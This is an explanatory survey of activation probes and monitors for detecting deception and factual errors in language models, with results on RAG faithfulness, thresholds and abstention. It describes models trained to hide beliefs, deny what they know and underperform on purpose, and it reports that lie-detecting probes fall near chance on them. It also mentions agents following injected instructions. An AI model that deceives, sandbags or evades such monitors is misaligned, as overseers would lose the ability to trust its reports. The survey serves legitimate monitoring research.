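The opposite test uses a model that denies something it believes. If a probe reads beliefs, its reading should contradict what the model says. *Did you lie?* (2026), by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that such a model is hard to build. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may learn to repeat the sentence without representing anything as false. In either case the model isn't lying, and the test wrongly labels its statement as a lie. The paper surveys seven existing families of models trained to deceive and finds limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

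They therefore trained 13 new models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, that reason in writing before answering. One kind holds the hidden belief that the user is female. When a user asks directly, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then answers that it has no such information.

The models had learned from written reasoning, so that reasoning alone might not show a real belief. The researchers therefore also gave them tasks that involve the belief indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, which requires a choice between masculine and feminine forms. The models based on Qwen 3.6 used the intended gender in 78% of these cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. On 94% of new math problems, models trained to do badly on English-language math questions reasoned about underperforming.

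The researchers compared these trained models with models they had only prompted to give wrong answers to trivia questions. They tested two activation probes. The Apollo probe learns to separate honest from deceptive contexts and averages its score over the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations as the model replies "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector doesn't read activations and instead uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

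| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUC was still 0.75, so lies still tended to score higher than honest answers. The threshold was poorly placed because the researchers had set it to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. This probe had had threshold problems before. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate, but the figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the published code.

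The drop has more than one cause. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did poorly when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to induce the gender secret, so they seem poorly suited to detecting this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training made the lie harder for it to detect.

A separate language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors this second model, because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning showed what the tested model believed. This bias is hard to avoid, because showing that a model believes the opposite of its answer already requires some way to detect the lie.

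All of these lies concern the user or the model's own behavior, and failed recall isn't lying, so the results don't measure how well a probe would detect a forgotten birthplace. They do directly test whether a probe can recover a belief that differs from the text, as a belief monitor would have to. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

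### What activations add to asking

A monitor could also ask the model how likely a claim is. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well the model's answer predicts what it does, without reading any activations. They treated a belief as a single hidden number, $z$, between 0 and 1, and tested whether it could explain many different responses about the same case.

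They used three tasks: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and predicting the result of a social science experiment. For each of 500 cases per task, they gave the model 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. For a yes/no decision $a_j$, they assume that

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

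with $\beta_j$ positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the decision more likely. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are specific to each prompt, while $z$ is specific to each case. If the model had no coherent belief, a value of $z$ inferred from some of its responses would not predict the others.

For the most capable models, it predicted them well, with a concordance index (which extends the AUC to outcomes with more than two values) between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models were less consistent and responded differently to bets and thresholds that should have led to the same decision.

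The researchers then inferred $z$ from a single reply in which the model stated a probability. They measured the share of predictive performance this retained,

$$\frac{c_{\text{stated}} - 0.5}{c_{\text{all}} - 0.5}$$

where $c_{\text{stated}}$ is the concordance index using only the stated probability and $c_{\text{all}}$ is the index using all the other responses. If $c_{\text{all}}$ were 0.90 and $c_{\text{stated}}$ were 0.87, the share would be 92.5%. In the best models it was over 90%. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

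This result concerns judgments under uncertainty, so it may not carry over to factual recall. A stated probability can also predict the model's behavior and still be wrong about the world. But if a strong model's stated probability already captures most of what determines its decisions, researchers need to show that a probe adds information beyond it.

There is some evidence, mostly from smaller models, that probes read what a model believes on factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked candidate answers better than P(True) did, and Obeso and colleagues' probes found errors in long answers that questioning the models mostly failed to reveal. Neither comparison covers the strongest current models, whose stated probabilities may be more informative.

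Reading activations also takes less computation, because a linear probe reuses vectors that the model has already computed, while asking about every claim in a biography requires a separate reply for each one. The activations can also come from the run that produced the answer, whereas asking in a new conversation may measure a somewhat different belief. When Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case, around half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. Asking at the end of the original run can reduce this problem.

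Reading activations would be most useful when a model won't report its beliefs honestly, since asking it won't work. But Cooney and colleagues found that probes were least reliable in that case. When a model is honest but recalls facts imperfectly, probes and direct questions sometimes do better on different inputs, and combining them can be more accurate than using either alone.

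## When supplied text and stored knowledge disagree

Many systems fetch documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then draw its answer from the documents or from its own weights. When the two disagree, a monitor has to determine which one the answer came from and whether that source is right.

### Faithful answers and true answers

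An answer is faithful if the supplied document supports it and true if it matches the facts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness errors from factual ones. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and either the document or the model's weights wrongly give Sydney instead of Canberra.

| | Model follows the document | Model follows its weights |
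|---|---|---|
| Document right (Canberra) | "Canberra": faithful and true | "Sydney": unfaithful and false |
| Document wrong (Sydney) | "Sydney": faithful and false | "Canberra": unfaithful and true |

The model may also give an answer that matches neither source, such as "Melbourne", which is always unfaithful and here also false.

A monitor that perfectly detected unfaithful answers, those that depart from the supplied document, could still miss most false answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 documents are right and 100 are wrong. The model follows 855 of the right documents and answers falsely in the other 45 cases. It follows 60 of the wrong documents and gives the true answer in the other 40 cases. The monitor would flag 85 answers, of which 45 are false, and would miss the 60 false answers that came from wrong documents.

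Models often follow wrong documents. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on trivia questions with different documents in the prompt. Llama 3 8B was right 71% of the time without a document and 89% of the time with a correct one. Accuracy fell to 36% when a language model had replaced the right answer in the document with a wrong one. Even an irrelevant document lowered accuracy to 58%.

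When a model only has to put supplied data into words, disbelieving the data seems to make little difference to how faithfully it does so. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models' descriptions of false data scored only 0.049 points lower on a 1-to-5 faithfulness scale than their descriptions of true data.

### How much the answer draws on each source

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, made an early attempt to measure the contribution of each source from activations. Their external context score measures use of the document. For a given attention head, they take the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights and average those tokens' final-layer vectors to get $e$. They compare this with $x$, the final-layer vector of the token the model is generating:

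$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert}$$

Their parametric knowledge score, $P$, measures how much an MLP changes the model's prediction. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the logit-lens readings before and after the MLP. The warning score adds up $P$ over selected later MLPs and subtracts $E$ over selected heads:

$$H = \alpha\sum P - \beta\sum E$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, so the score is highest when the MLPs contribute a lot and the answer has little in common with the document.

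On Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had a higher average external context score for answers without hallucinations than for hallucinated ones. The later MLPs contributed more to hallucinated answers than to the others. The heads usually attended to the right passage, but the model lost the information afterwards.

The better of ReDeEP's two versions had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82 for three Llama models on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had checked against documents. This was only 0.02 to 0.04 above the best alternative for each model. On a second, smaller set, the lead was 0.03 to 0.12.

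ReDeEP relies on a fixed selection of attention heads, which may not suit every conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that favored the document and heads that favored stored knowledge switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. But *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that document information and stored knowledge travel through largely separate attention circuits. It may therefore be possible to tell the two apart, even if no fixed set of heads always does so.

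Sun and colleagues tested ReDeEP only with accurate and relevant documents, where departing from the document is a mistake. *LUMINA* (2025), a later detector based on the same idea, likewise assumes the document contains enough information to answer. If the document were wrong, a large contribution from the weights could mean the model was correcting it.

### Distance between answer and document

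Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, compare the answer's activations with the document itself. They average the activations of up to eight informative answer tokens at a middle layer to get a vector $a$. A separate embedding model turns the document into another vector, and a linear map fitted on 200 examples converts this into a vector $d$ that is comparable with $a$. The warning score is the Mahalanobis distance between them:

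$$D = \sqrt{(a-d)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-d)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations vary in each direction, so a difference adds more to the distance when it lies in a direction where they usually vary little. Suppose the vectors have two entries, with variances of 4 and 0.25 and no correlation. A difference of $(2, 0)$ gives a distance of 1, while a difference of $(1, 1)$ gives about 2.06, even though its Euclidean length is smaller.

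In one of their examples, the answer is that a therapy reduces mortality. The distance is 3.2 when the document reports a significant reduction and 7.8 when it reports no effect. The threshold is about 5.4, so the monitor flags only the second case.

LatentAudit had an AUC of 0.942 for Llama 3 8B on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. GPT-4o scored 0.948 when it read the document and judged the answer, but it took about five seconds per answer, while LatentAudit's distance calculation took less than a millisecond. LatentAudit was weaker when the document was relevant but incomplete. Each answer in HotpotQA depends on two passages. When the researchers removed one, LatentAudit detected these cases with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.86 across four models.

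Yu and colleagues created the unsupported cases by altering documents or answers, which probably makes them easier to detect than natural errors. Results for Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which Sun and colleagues also used for comparison, suggest the same. With Llama 3 8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.88 on PubMedQA in the LatentAudit study but 0.71 on RAGTruth's human-labelled answers in Sun and colleagues' study. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but LatentAudit's 0.942 is unlikely to hold in ordinary use.

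The settings transfer fairly well between subjects. When the researchers calibrated the monitor on PubMedQA instead of HotpotQA, the AUC on HotpotQA fell from 0.928 to 0.916. The reverse swap lowered the AUC on PubMedQA from 0.942 to 0.902.

These monitors don't replace a monitor of recall. *RAGognizer* (2026) tested hallucination detectors when the model had a document that agreed with its stored knowledge, a document that contradicted it, or no document. Most detectors did well when the document agreed, but all did much worse without one. RAGognizer's own detector, trained on answers with documents, came second in the no-document test with an AUC of only 0.69.

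LatentAudit also can't detect errors in a document. Yu and colleagues point out that it checks whether the answer follows the evidence, so a faithful answer repeats any errors the evidence contains.

### Decoding what the model has understood

If a model's answer is unfaithful to the supplied text, the model may have misunderstood the text, or it may have understood the text but answered differently. A second model could check the answer against the text, but it couldn't tell which had happened. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) try to decode what the answering model has understood.

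The first set of probes finds the concepts in a passage such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." One probe identifies names and another identifies occupations. Both return nothing at tokens that contain neither. Together they recover Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist, but not who does which job.

To match them, the researchers use a part of the activation vector that links related words. They score the match between a name's vector $z_s$ and an occupation's vector $z_t$ as

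$$d(z_s, z_t) = z_s^\top\, U S^2 U^\top z_t$$

The 50 columns of $U$ are the directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, that carry most of this linking information, and $S$ gives each direction a weight. Each occupation goes to the name with the highest score. If "nurse" scores higher with "Greg" than with "Laura", the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

Feng and colleagues found these directions by first erasing the linking information from a passage about two people, so that the model could only guess who had which attribute. They then calculated which small changes to the activations for a name and an attribute, made together, would restore the right answer. When they swapped this part of the activations between two names, the model's answers swapped too, so the model uses this information when it answers.

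Each test passage gave the country, occupation and favorite food of each of two people. The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the probes with asking the model directly under ordinary conditions, with a prompt that began "Always answer the opposite," and after fine-tuning the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages.

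The table shows the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct statements in the output divided by the number of distinct statements that appear in the output, the answer key or both. If the answer key has six statements and the output contains five of them plus one wrong one, the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

| Passages | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
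| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, "opposite" instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction changed the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. After the fine-tuning, the model got every question wrong, yet most of the correct information was still decodable. The probes were less reliable at recovering a whole passage, getting all six statements right in 55% of the ordinary stories, compared with 93% for asking the model.

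The decoded state isn't always faithful either. When a passage gave people genders that contradicted the stereotypes for their jobs, both the model and the probes made more mistakes, though the probes were less biased. This suggests that the bias affects the model's representation of the passage to some extent, as well as its answers.

All the results come from one 13-billion-parameter model and a small closed world, in which each type of attribute had 14 to 60 possible values. In a passage with three people, the matching score didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The probes decode statements in the prompt, so if a document contains a mistake, a correct reading of it will repeat that mistake.

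### Measuring two competing answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measure the stored answer and the supplied one together. In their running example, they tell the model in the prompt that the capital of France is New York, then ask it for the capital. Their measure, Belief Dominance, tracks "Paris" and "New York" throughout the reasoning the model writes before answering.

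The researchers use Patchscopes to turn each activation vector into text, with the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about" followed by a placeholder. They try several insertion layers and set $\psi(h, b)$ to 1 if the answer $b$ appears in any of the resulting texts, and to 0 otherwise. Belief Dominance averages this over all the vectors they read, from $T$ tokens and $L$ layers:

$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{TL}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$$

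If "Paris" appears for 90 of 200 vectors and "New York" for 30, their scores are 0.45 and 0.15. The difference of 0.30 favors "Paris", the stored answer. In practice, the researchers count only tokens where they could decode at least one of the two answers.

The experiment used factual questions that the models answered correctly when given no misleading claim, and varied the claim's source and the instructions. The table gives the median difference between the stored answer and the claim's answer, where a positive number favors the stored answer.

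| Text added to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Wrong claim, no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Wrong claim from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Wrong claim from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Wrong claim, told to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Wrong claim, told to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

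Asserting the wrong answer has a much larger effect than mentioning it neutrally, so the presence of the words alone doesn't explain the result. The source matters less. Compared with giving no source, attributing the claim to Britannica strengthens the effect only slightly, and attributing it to Reddit weakens the effect somewhat.

The difference also tended to be positive when the models chose the stored answer and negative when they chose the supplied one. To test whether the activations influence the choice, the researchers repeatedly added a vector encoding the unchosen answer during the reasoning. On factual questions, this shifted the relative scores of the two answers in the intended direction 67% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same.

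Belief Dominance may agree with the model's choice partly because of the written reasoning. If the model has just written "New York", the activations at those words will probably decode to "New York", whatever it answers later. A useful control would count how often the reasoning mentions each answer and test whether Belief Dominance predicts the choice better than those counts do. The researchers leave the comparison with the generated text to future work.

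They also count any concept that emerges in the activations as a "belief", whether or not the model represents the claim as true. "New York" could be prominent because the model is considering the claim in order to reject it. Averaging over the whole reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Using the method as a runtime monitor would take a lot of compute. It needs hundreds of insertions per token, and at 200 per token, 100 tokens of reasoning would require 20,000 short extra texts. It also needs both candidate answers in advance. As with the composer's birthplace, asking again in a separate run would usually reveal the conflict with less compute. Here, that run would leave out the claim.

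### Whether the document deserves trust

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's activations can help judge a supplied document. They first gave the models no documents and used a classifier on the activations at the first token of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct. The classifier was right about 75% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 63% of the time on average on the trivia questions. Its AUC was 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the model. The researchers didn't test whether the classifier detects errors caused by a misleading document.

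To compare documents, they combined ReDeEP's two measures into a score,

$$\Psi = E - \lambda P$$

where $\lambda$ puts the measures on the same scale. On average across four models, the correct document scored higher than the wrong one for 79% of questions, and higher than an irrelevant one for 84%. When the researchers instead asked the models how confident they were with each document, confidence was higher with the correct document than with the wrong one for only about 20% of questions. Equal confidence counted as a failure, however, so this doesn't mean that the models usually preferred the wrong document.

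This is evidence that activations respond to a document's quality in ways that stated confidence doesn't reveal. But, as with ranking answers, comparing two documents for the same question is easier than judging one on its own. The wrong documents were also edited copies of the correct ones, so the score may partly reflect inconsistencies the editing introduced.

The parametric knowledge score is also hard to interpret by itself. Liu and colleagues expected a high value to indicate confidence when the model answers without a document, whereas ReDeEP treats a high value as a warning when the document is right. Choosing between these interpretations requires information about whether the document is right, which a monitor may not have.

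### Which errors each monitor can detect

The table below applies the methods to the three cases where the document, the answer, or both are wrong. Most entries for wrong documents are inferences from how the methods work.

| Monitor | Right document, false answer from weights | Wrong document, false answer from document | Wrong document, true answer from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | Can flag the error | Likely to miss it | Likely false alarm |
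| LatentAudit | Can flag the error | Misses it | Likely false alarm |
| Propositional probes, compared with the answer | Can flag the error | Miss it | False alarm |
| Belief Dominance | Favors the stored answer | Favors the document's answer | Favors the stored answer |
| LLM Microscope's document score | Doesn't check the answer | May rank the document below a correct one | May rank the document below a correct one |

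Belief Dominance would give similar readings in the first and last cases, although the answer is false in one and true in the other. It can show that the two sources disagree and which one prevails, but not which one is right.

A model trained before an election may have stored the name of the previous president, while a new document correctly names the winner. The activations could show the same conflict if the document were wrong and the stored name were still correct. Deciding which name is correct requires evidence from outside the run, such as the document's date or a second independent source.

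## Turning a score into a decision about the answer

To use a monitor, someone has to choose the score at which it warns and what happens after a warning. Both choices depend on what fraction of its warnings are right, which depends partly on how often the model is wrong.

### What a warning is worth

The best detector for long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* catches about 70% of wrong entities at a 10% false positive rate. Suppose it scores 1,000 entities, 100 of which are wrong. It flags 70 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so 44% of the 160 flagged entities are wrong. Of the 840 it doesn't flag, 30 are wrong, an error rate of about 3.6%, compared with 10% for all 1,000.

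If a more accurate model got only 20 of the 1,000 entities wrong, the same detector would flag 14 of those and 98 correct ones. Only 12.5% of its flags would be right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the items is wrong and the detector catches a share $r$ of the errors at a false positive rate $f$, its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

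| Entities that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 entities | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 87.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 160 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 112 | 12.5% | 0.7% |

These figures assume that the detector works equally well in all three cases. Those in the bottom row may be too optimistic, since the detectors did worse on text from larger models.

Many probe tests resemble the top row. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) paired right answers with wrong ones, so about half of the answers in each test were wrong. On TruthfulQA, a linear probe on Mistral 7B was 80% accurate. If it was equally accurate on right and wrong answers, about 80% of the answers it flagged as wrong were wrong. With the same accuracy, that figure would be 31% if only 10% of answers were wrong.

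A better detector can give less trustworthy warnings if the model it monitors makes fewer errors. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained linear probes to detect wrong answers to medical questions. Of the four models' probes, the one on Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AUC (0.863), and the one on PMC-LLaMA 7B, a medical model, had the lowest (0.767). But at thresholds that caught 90% of the errors, 41% of the flagged Llama answers were wrong, compared with 74% for PMC-LLaMA. Llama's flags were less reliable because it got only 21% of the questions wrong, while PMC-LLaMA got 57% wrong.

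Even PMC-LLaMA's 74% precision is less useful than it looks, because a method that reads no activations can match it. The questions came from four datasets, and the model got 74% wrong in the two based on medical exams but only 13% wrong in the other two. Flagging every exam answer would have caught 94% of the errors with the same precision.

### Setting the threshold

If the score is a reliable probability of error, the threshold follows from the costs. A warning is worthwhile when

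$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{missed error}}}$$

If missing an error is four times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should warn whenever $p$ is above 0.2.

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of errors, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are wrong. Calibration depends on how common errors are. When the error rate changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, and right and wrong answers otherwise produce the same activations as before, the corrected score $p'$ is given by

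$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose half the answers in the training data were wrong, and the probe gives a new answer a 0.8 probability of being wrong. If only 10% of answers are wrong in actual use, that probability should be about 0.31, and if 2% are wrong, it should be about 0.08. A monitor that used the uncorrected probabilities would greatly overestimate the chance that an answer is wrong.

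A change of topic can also make the probe worse at ranking answers, and changing the threshold can't fix that. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained a probe for Llama on one of the exam datasets, its AUC was 0.859 on that dataset but 0.630 on a set of questions about biomedical research. A probe trained on the research questions had an AUC of 0.834 on those and 0.555 on the exam questions.

Replacing the model requires at least a new threshold and usually a new probe, because another model's activations encode information along different directions. Changing how the same model runs is less of a problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that those reading the prompt still worked after the batch size or numerical precision changed.

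A carefully set threshold can still fail on new data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studied the behavior of AI agents rather than factual errors, but the problem is the same. In one test, a probe predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in text the agent read. Thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20% on new tasks. Another version of the probe ranked individual attempts with an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once.

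A strict threshold also requires a minimum number of labelled examples. To be 95% sure that the false positive rate is at most 5%, we need at least 59 independent correct answers, with the threshold set at the highest score among them. The threshold would be too low only if all 59 scores fell below the true 95th percentile, which has a probability of $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. For a 10% limit, 29 examples are enough. These sample sizes account for chance variation in the sample, but the limit may not hold if the topic changes.

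The false positive rate also has to refer to whatever the warning affects. As Gao points out, a 5% chance of a false alarm on each item becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent items. For a biography with 40 correct entities and a 10% rate per entity, the chance is

$$1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 98.5\%$$

A monitor that withheld every answer containing a flag would withhold nearly all correct biographies of that length. Limiting this to one in ten correct biographies would require a false positive rate of about 0.26% per entity. Fewer correct biographies would be withheld at a given rate if false alarms tend to cluster in the same answers.

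### Declining to answer

Obeso and colleagues tested the simplest response to a warning, which is to stop the answer and reply that the system doesn't know. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the system did this if any token scored above a threshold. They used the version of their detector that adds small adapters to the model and penalises changes to its output.

Without monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. The table shows the results for all five models as answers per 1,000 questions.

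| Model | Correct, no monitor | Correct, with monitor | Wrong, no monitor | Wrong, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the monitor removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that meaningfully reducing errors requires losing about half of the correct answers.

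About 80% of the answers that the monitor withheld were wrong, but mainly because the model did so badly on SimpleQA. If only 10% of the model's answers had been wrong, and the monitor had withheld the same fraction of wrong answers and the same fraction of correct ones, about 86% of the withheld answers would have been correct.

Whether the monitor helps depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$ points. Per 1,000 questions, Llama 3.3 70B scores $212 - 549c$ without the monitor and $96 - 95c$ with it, so the monitor helps if $c$ is above about 0.26. If $c$ is above about 1, declining every question would be better still, because half of the answers the monitor lets through are wrong. A lower threshold would make the answers more accurate but leave even fewer of them.

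The experiment compares the monitor only with no monitoring, so it doesn't show that reading activations is necessary. On short answers, the model's output probabilities may work as well or better. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with a confidence measure based on the probability of the answer's tokens. On 500 TriviaQA questions, confidence detected errors better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5 7B, the confidence measure had an AUC of 0.752, compared with 0.671 for the probe. (The paper's abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but its results table gives 0.101.) A probe can still flag a likely error before the answer begins, when the confidence measure isn't yet available.

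### Why detecting an error doesn't correct it

A warning score is a single number, so it can't identify the right answer. If a model gives "Vienna" as a composer's birthplace and a probe assigns that answer a warning score of 0.9, the birthplace could still be any other city. Rejecting an answer reveals the right one only when there are two possibilities.

Some researchers have tried to correct errors by steering, which would work if the direction that separates right from wrong answers also controlled which fact the model recalls. Roy and colleagues tested this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the residual stream just before the first token of the answer, at the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths in both directions, and none of the 42 combinations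 of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

It is surprising that steering corrected no errors at all, because an intervention that changed many answers should occasionally produce a right one by luck. The steering may have changed too few answers, or disrupted the model too much, to test the idea properly. It also affected only one layer and one position. Simhi and colleagues steered 48 attention heads and did correct some errors on questions whose answers the models had stored. Steering can therefore sometimes help in such cases, but most errors remain.

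Vankadaru and colleagues tried a different kind of intervention on four models and four medical datasets. Their probes read neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP after its non-linear function. They changed the neurons that contributed most to the MLP's output, or shifted activations along the direction in which they varied most, or along the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers. As controls, they changed random neurons, used unrelated directions, or set the intervention's strength to zero.

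Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on the study's scale, and changing random neurons shifted it by 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely. After correction for multiple tests, the targeted interventions did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Several of these tests included fewer than 50 wrong answers, which was too few to detect much.

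The probe results suggest one reason for the failure. A random set of 500 neurons detected errors almost as well as the best selection (for example, the AUCs for BioMistral 7B were 0.807 and 0.808). If hundreds of neurons carry similar information, the rest can still influence the answer after an experimenter changes a few.

The direction may also represent whether recall is succeeding, without containing the fact itself. This would fit the Michael Batkin example, in which activating Claude's "known answer" features made it name a sport but didn't give it the missing fact.

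### Checking what the monitor flags

If the system can't correct the answer directly, it can show the user the warning or look for the right answer elsewhere. A false alarm then wastes some time or attention, but it doesn't discard a correct answer as a refusal would.

The simplest option is to mark the doubtful words. Obeso and colleagues illustrate this by highlighting tokens in yellow, with stronger colors for higher scores and no highlighting for scores below 0.4. They don't report testing whether the highlights help readers find errors. If 10% of entities are wrong, more than half of the marks will be on correct entities. If 2% are wrong, seven out of eight marks will be on correct entities, and readers may well start ignoring the marks.

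A model can also spend longer thinking about a flagged question. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, thinking helped much more with facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly than with facts they hadn't stored. If a model has stored a falsehood, it may only repeat it after thinking longer. Calderon and colleagues didn't use a monitor to choose when the models should think, so the benefit of doing that is unknown.

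Searching for a document can help in all of these cases if the document is right. In Liu and colleagues' tests, wrong and even irrelevant documents made Llama 3 8B less accurate than it was with no document. Searching after a false alarm can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Roy and colleagues propose using a probe on the question to decide when to search, but they did not test this.

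A monitor can make the search for errors more efficient even when its precision is low. In the example with 100 wrong entities out of 1,000, checking the 160 flagged entities would find 70 errors, while checking 160 at random would find about 16. With 20 wrong entities, checking the 112 flagged ones would find 14 errors instead of about two. A smaller share of the flags are correct in the second case, but checking them finds about 6 times as many errors as random checking, compared with about 4 times in the first.

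The same flags might take a person too long to check. If each check took two minutes, the reviewer would spend about five minutes per error found in the first case and 16 minutes in the second. The reviewer would also miss the 30% of errors that the monitor didn't flag. There is still no evidence that a human reviewer and an activation monitor together beat either one alone on factual errors, and Gao also did not measure the cost of human review.

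### Running costs and access to the model

Running a probe takes very little time compared with generating an answer. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed five probes on LLaMA-2-7B. Each took between 1.55 and 6.66 milliseconds per answer, less than 0.2% of the total time of about 4.33 seconds for generating and checking the answer.

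These probes read up to 96 tokens at all 32 layers at once, and the activations for each answer take about 25 MB. Rerunning the slowest probe after every token would take about 0.64 seconds for a 96-token answer, which is no longer negligible. A linear probe avoids this delay because it needs only one weighted sum per token.

Recording the activations also slows the model very little. When Gao captured one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the delay was too small to measure for a single request and was 0.067% for a batch of eight. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 small monitors at once and kept 97% to 98% of the model's normal output speed. Each monitor applied a few logical rules to about four sparse-autoencoder features.

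A separate checking model needs more memory than a probe. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes on Llama 3.2 3B with safety classifiers that screen each prompt before the main model runs. Peak memory use was 6.5 to 7.0 GB with the probes and 8.0 to 22.8 GB with the separate classifiers. Methods that sample several answers mainly take more time. Five extra answers at 4.33 seconds each would take almost 22 seconds if generated one after another.

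Labeling and responding to warnings therefore take the most resources. When the topic changes, someone has to collect new labels or at least check that the old threshold still works.

A probe also needs access to the model's activations. Probing an open model doesn't take special equipment. Aiersilan ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Users of a closed model usually receive only text and perhaps token probabilities. Either the provider would have to run the probe and share its score, or users would have to run the text through an open model and probe that model instead.

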